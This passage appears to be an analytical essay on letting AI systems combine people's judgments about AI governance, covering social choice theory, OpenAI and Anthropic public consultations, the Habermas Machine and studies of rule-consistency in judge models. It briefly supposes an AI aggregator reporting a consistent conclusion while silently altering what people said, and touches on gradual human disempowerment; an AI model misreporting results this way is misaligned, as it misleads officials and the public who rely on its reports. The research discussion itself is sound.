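Gradual disempowerment fits this model badly. Governments can forbid a release or require a test, but people would not hand over an economy in a single act. They would do it through millions of decisions to use an AI system instead of a person, most of them reasonable and nearly all of them reversible when made. Separate countries could slow the process by taxing AI companies and sharing the proceeds, or by keeping humans in certain posts. If competition weakened these protections, countries would need to agree on a minimum that none of them would undercut, as some have tried to do for corporate taxes. They would have to agree while people still had enough influence over their governments to insist on it.

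## Letting an AI system combine people's judgments

The distance-based procedure treats all people and all questions alike, but it would be hard to run for the whole world. Someone would have to write dozens of connected questions, translate them and get billions of people to answer them. A straw vote would take even more work, since people would have to discuss each contradiction and vote again. AI systems could interview people in their own languages, read what they say and draft compromises, which might make such procedures practical. But a single company or government agency might run the system, and its staff could influence humanity's official judgments.

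*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes aligning the most powerful AI systems with "the will of humanity". It represents this will as an enormous table with a row for each person, recording how much that person wants each possible future. To reach a decision, someone has to combine all the rows into one, and the paper takes no firm position on how. The operator (whoever runs the AI system) would also decide whom to ask, what to ask, how to fill in missing answers, how to remove contradictions and what to report.

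### Choosing the people and the questions

OpenAI has tried a small version of this, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 chatbot prompts and ranked four possible responses to each. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers and AI models proposed changes to the rules, and the company adopted some and postponed or rejected others.

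OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that consultations like this help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used". That is a lot to expect from 1,000 people when about a third of them lived in the United States, all of them could read English, and the company chose the prompts.

The choice of participants could easily change the vote on release. In that example, the distance-based procedure adopts the view of the largest camp, the 40% who accept only P (control). If the second-largest camp, the 34% who accept everything, were a fifth more likely than other people to take part, they would become the largest camp among the participants, and humanity would release the system. This could happen if the operator recruited people through an AI company's own products. About 62% of participants would still oppose release, so the sample would not look obviously wrong.

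In an earlier project, Anthropic and a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to suggest and vote on principles for a "constitution", a list of rules that a language model learns to follow. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on a standard constitution. But researchers produced the final text by modifying the participants' statements, according to *C3AI* (2025).

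A publicly sourced constitution works much like the premise-based procedure, because people vote on principles and the model derives its behavior from them. OpenAI's consultation was closer to the conclusion-based procedure, because people judged particular responses and the company inferred principles from their choices. The two methods can produce opposite results from the same participants. If an operator asked people only about control and shared benefits, the model would conclude that humanity approves of release. But 66% would choose a response advising against release if the operator asked them to compare it with one recommending release.

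*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public repeatedly draft, test and revise a constitution for publicly owned models. People could then see what their principles led to before settling on them, as in a straw vote. They might still have trouble agreeing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that in earlier experiments funded by OpenAI, opinions on polarizing issues were hard to combine and public opinion often shifted.

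Developers already combine people's judgments when they train models. In the standard method, people compare pairs of responses, a scoring program learns to predict their choices, and the model learns to produce responses with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that, under ideal conditions, these scores rank responses in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. A response scores well if a randomly chosen person is likely to prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

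One weakness of the Borda count is that adding near-copies of a response can change the scores. Listing a question twice can similarly change the result of distance-based voting. An AI system that wrote a ballot from people's own words would have to recognize when differently worded statements express the same thought, and the operator could influence the result by deciding which statements count as the same.

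### Answers that nobody gave

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, uses AI to help small groups find common ground. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a team that includes several of its makers, describe how it works:

1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
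2. A language model drafts a number of statements (32, for example) that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the best ones from these predictions.
4. The participants rank the best drafts themselves and criticize the winner. The system then writes new versions, and they vote again.

The process took about 15 minutes per question. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave minority views more weight than their share of the group, which some people would welcome and others would find unfair.

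But a statement that everyone endorses may not settle anything. In the vote on release, a mediator that selects the most popular statement would probably choose the standard for release that everybody accepts, which would leave the officials without a decision. Tessler and colleagues warn that their method could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance" in large groups.

The predictions in the third step give the operator a less visible kind of influence. Suppose the operator saves time by asking half the world about control and the other half about shared benefits, and an AI system predicts everyone's missing answer. If the system predicted answers as if people who are optimistic about one question are also optimistic about the other, it could get both totals right, at 74% and 60%, but conclude that 60% of people support release when only 34% do.

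Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them. This is a good safeguard, because people can check their own answers without understanding the rest of the system. Checking takes time, though, and *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the main remaining limit on AI-mediated discussion. The paper proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. People would then have more to check, because their representatives could take positions on questions the people themselves had never considered.

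Large groups could also work in tiers. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. Each table agrees on a statement, each group of ten tables combines its statements into one, and the ten groups then combine theirs. Residents can inspect the statements at every level, which is easier than checking one summary of 1,000 opinions.

Tiers create a new way to manipulate the result, however. If every level decided by majority, a view could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six groups, or 216 people out of 1,000. The 340 residents who favor release could win if the operator chose where they sat. Assigning seats by public lottery would make that outcome very unlikely. The Habermas Machine might be less vulnerable because it looks for common ground instead of counting majorities.

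### Making the answers fit together

Once the system has collected yes-or-no answers and the links between them, logic solvers can usually apply the distance-based rule to make the answers consistent, so this step doesn't need AI. A language model becomes useful when people give their views in ordinary language and nobody has spelled out the links. The model then has to decide what the principles require and what to do when they conflict.

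Letting an AI system combine people's judgments leaves it a lot of discretion. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, took records of people choosing between two AI responses and had language models extract principles that might explain the choices. They then applied the same principles in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and picked a response. In the other, each principle counted as a vote for one of the responses. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time, and better-written principles raised this to 78%. Even then, the choice of method changed the result in 22% of cases.

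Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested whether models apply a rule the same way on its own and as part of a list. Six models judged 500 conversations against a simplified, 57-rule version of OpenAI's Model Spec. A model's verdict on the whole list conflicted with its separate verdicts on the rules in roughly 10–30% of cases when the list had only two rules, and in 40–80% when it had all 57.

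In one conversation, a chatbot said that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. A model judged this a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation when given all the rules. The models were nearly always more lenient when given the whole list.

When Liao and colleagues made the models write down a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict, the two almost always matched. The models had removed the contradictions by judging the individual rules differently. An AI system that combined humanity's views could similarly report that people doubt the benefits will be shared and therefore reject release, without mentioning that 60% had said the benefits would be shared. Because the report would be consistent, readers could detect the change only by checking the original answers.

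None of the six models was among the strongest available by then, and stronger models might do better. Making the models go through every rule reduced the inconsistency in three of them and increased it in two. Training one model to be consistent helped considerably, and so did rewriting the rules. But whoever trains the model has to decide which should take priority when they conflict, its separate verdicts or its verdict on the whole list, and this is another choice that could change humanity's answers.

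The principles themselves may also conflict. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, used a language model to search for contradictions in OpenAI's full Model Spec, which contained 405 rules by their count. The search produced 13 candidates, of which they confirmed five. For example, one rule requires a model to leave alone any part of a text that the user hasn't asked it to change, and another requires that code should normally run. If a user asks the model only to add comments to a broken program, it can't follow both.

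Xie and colleagues define a contradiction as a conflict between two rules, so their method could miss the contradictions that majority voting creates, which involve at least three rules. In the vote on release, each pair of majority views is compatible, but all three together are not. No one seems to have published a test for such contradictions in a publicly sourced constitution. OpenAI acknowledges that the participants in its consultation judged behavior in isolation, without weighing one principle against another.

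Research on groups of AI agents has not filled this gap either. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) examined 1,980 discussions in which five AI agents debated topics from citizens' assemblies. The discussions were about as respectful and well argued as those between people, but they produced only small gains in "intersubjective consistency", which roughly means that participants who agree on the considerations also agree on what to do. This measure is useful for checking whether a discussion connects reasons to conclusions, but it does not test whether the group's majority views are compatible with each other.

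### Reporting the result

Even an accurate report can mislead. In the vote on release, the operator could truthfully announce that 74% of people think humanity can control the system and that 60% expect its benefits to be widely shared. It could also truthfully announce that 66% oppose release. Officials who saw only the first announcement would probably approve release.

AI summaries may also leave out unusual views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions. The summaries improved as the models read more opinions, but only up to about 100. In a further test with 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, the summaries represented people who thought they were in a minority less well than everyone else. The gap was fairly small, at most 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it appeared across all the models.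 Its exact size is uncertain because the scores came from another AI model whose ratings matched people's only moderately well. Newer models may write better summaries, but a small bias that always runs in the same direction would still matter if governments relied on the summaries.

### Voting theory as a guide

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel surveyed three ways to choose values for AI when people disagree about morality. The first was to look for principles that different moral traditions already share. The second was to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. The third was to combine people's views using social choice theory, the study of voting and collective decisions, which includes the impossibility theorems.

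*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) develops the third idea by treating an AI system as a voting rule that takes a request and people's stated preferences and returns a response. Researchers can test it against the standards they use for other voting rules. For example, people should never get a worse result because they took part, and the system should not choose a response if everyone prefers another available one. Since AI systems are too unpredictable to guarantee that they will always meet these standards, Bachmann and colleagues suggest measuring how often a system fails.

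Auditors could learn a lot from these tests without understanding how the system works. They could swap two people's answers to see whether the system treats both people equally, or change a few percent of the answers to see whether public opinion affects the result. Equal treatment would not be enough, because a system that ignores everyone also treats everyone equally. Bachmann and colleagues therefore also suggest comparing the system's response with the one it gives when it receives no preferences.

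The impossibility theorems apply to any AI system whose results depend only on what people tell it, however intelligent the system is. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends these theorems from yes-or-no questions to numbers. In its example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's estimate of the total equals the product of their other two estimates. But the median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a total of €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion.

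The median is a good way to combine answers to a single question, such as how many years the makers of an AI system should test it, because nobody can pull it towards their own view by exaggerating. But Dietrich and List prove that this protection does not generally extend to three or more connected questions. If a rule handles every combination of consistent views, always gives consistent results, counts everyone equally and favors neither side when a group splits between two views, people can sometimes gain by answering falsely. An AI system could make such a rule easier to run, but it might also help people work out which false answers would benefit them.

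### Whether people can contest the result

The main argument against an AI aggregator is that people may be unable to tell whether it has represented them correctly. Tessler and colleagues point out that a statement combining 1,000 opinions is already hard to check, because it might rest on opinions nobody expressed. OpenAI did not ask its participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it concedes that people may find a largely automated process less legitimate. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports the scholar Volpe's objection that a machine built to produce consensus may undermine discussion in which people reason freely with one another.

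Written principles are at least easier to examine than the scores that models learn from people's choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a constitution lets the public understand and debate the values that developers put into a model. The experiments by Clifford and Liao and their colleagues suggest that this advantage is limited, because people who approve of a principle may not know how a model will apply it.

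Other AI systems could check the result, but they may make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine AI judges were so similar that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. Using models from several companies as checkers may help. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave better answers after discussing a problem than researchers got by combining their separate answers. The tasks included forecasting and detecting hidden malicious behavior. Even so, these checks would be a poor substitute for letting people see how the operator reached the result.

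The operator could let outsiders check most of the process by using AI only where it is needed. An AI system could interview people and suggest questions, and people could confirm their own answers. The operator would then publish the totals for each question, and an ordinary program would apply a rule that everyone knew in advance. Publishing each person's full set of answers would allow more checks, but dozens of answers could reveal who someone is. The distance-based procedure needs only the totals, so any university or newspaper could repeat the calculation without seeing anyone's ballot.

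This arrangement would not need a central authority to interpret humanity's will, but someone would still have to choose the questions. Several independent organizations could each draft a ballot and try it on a random sample of people. If one ballot led to release and another to refusal, officials would know before the world voted that the decision depended on the wording.
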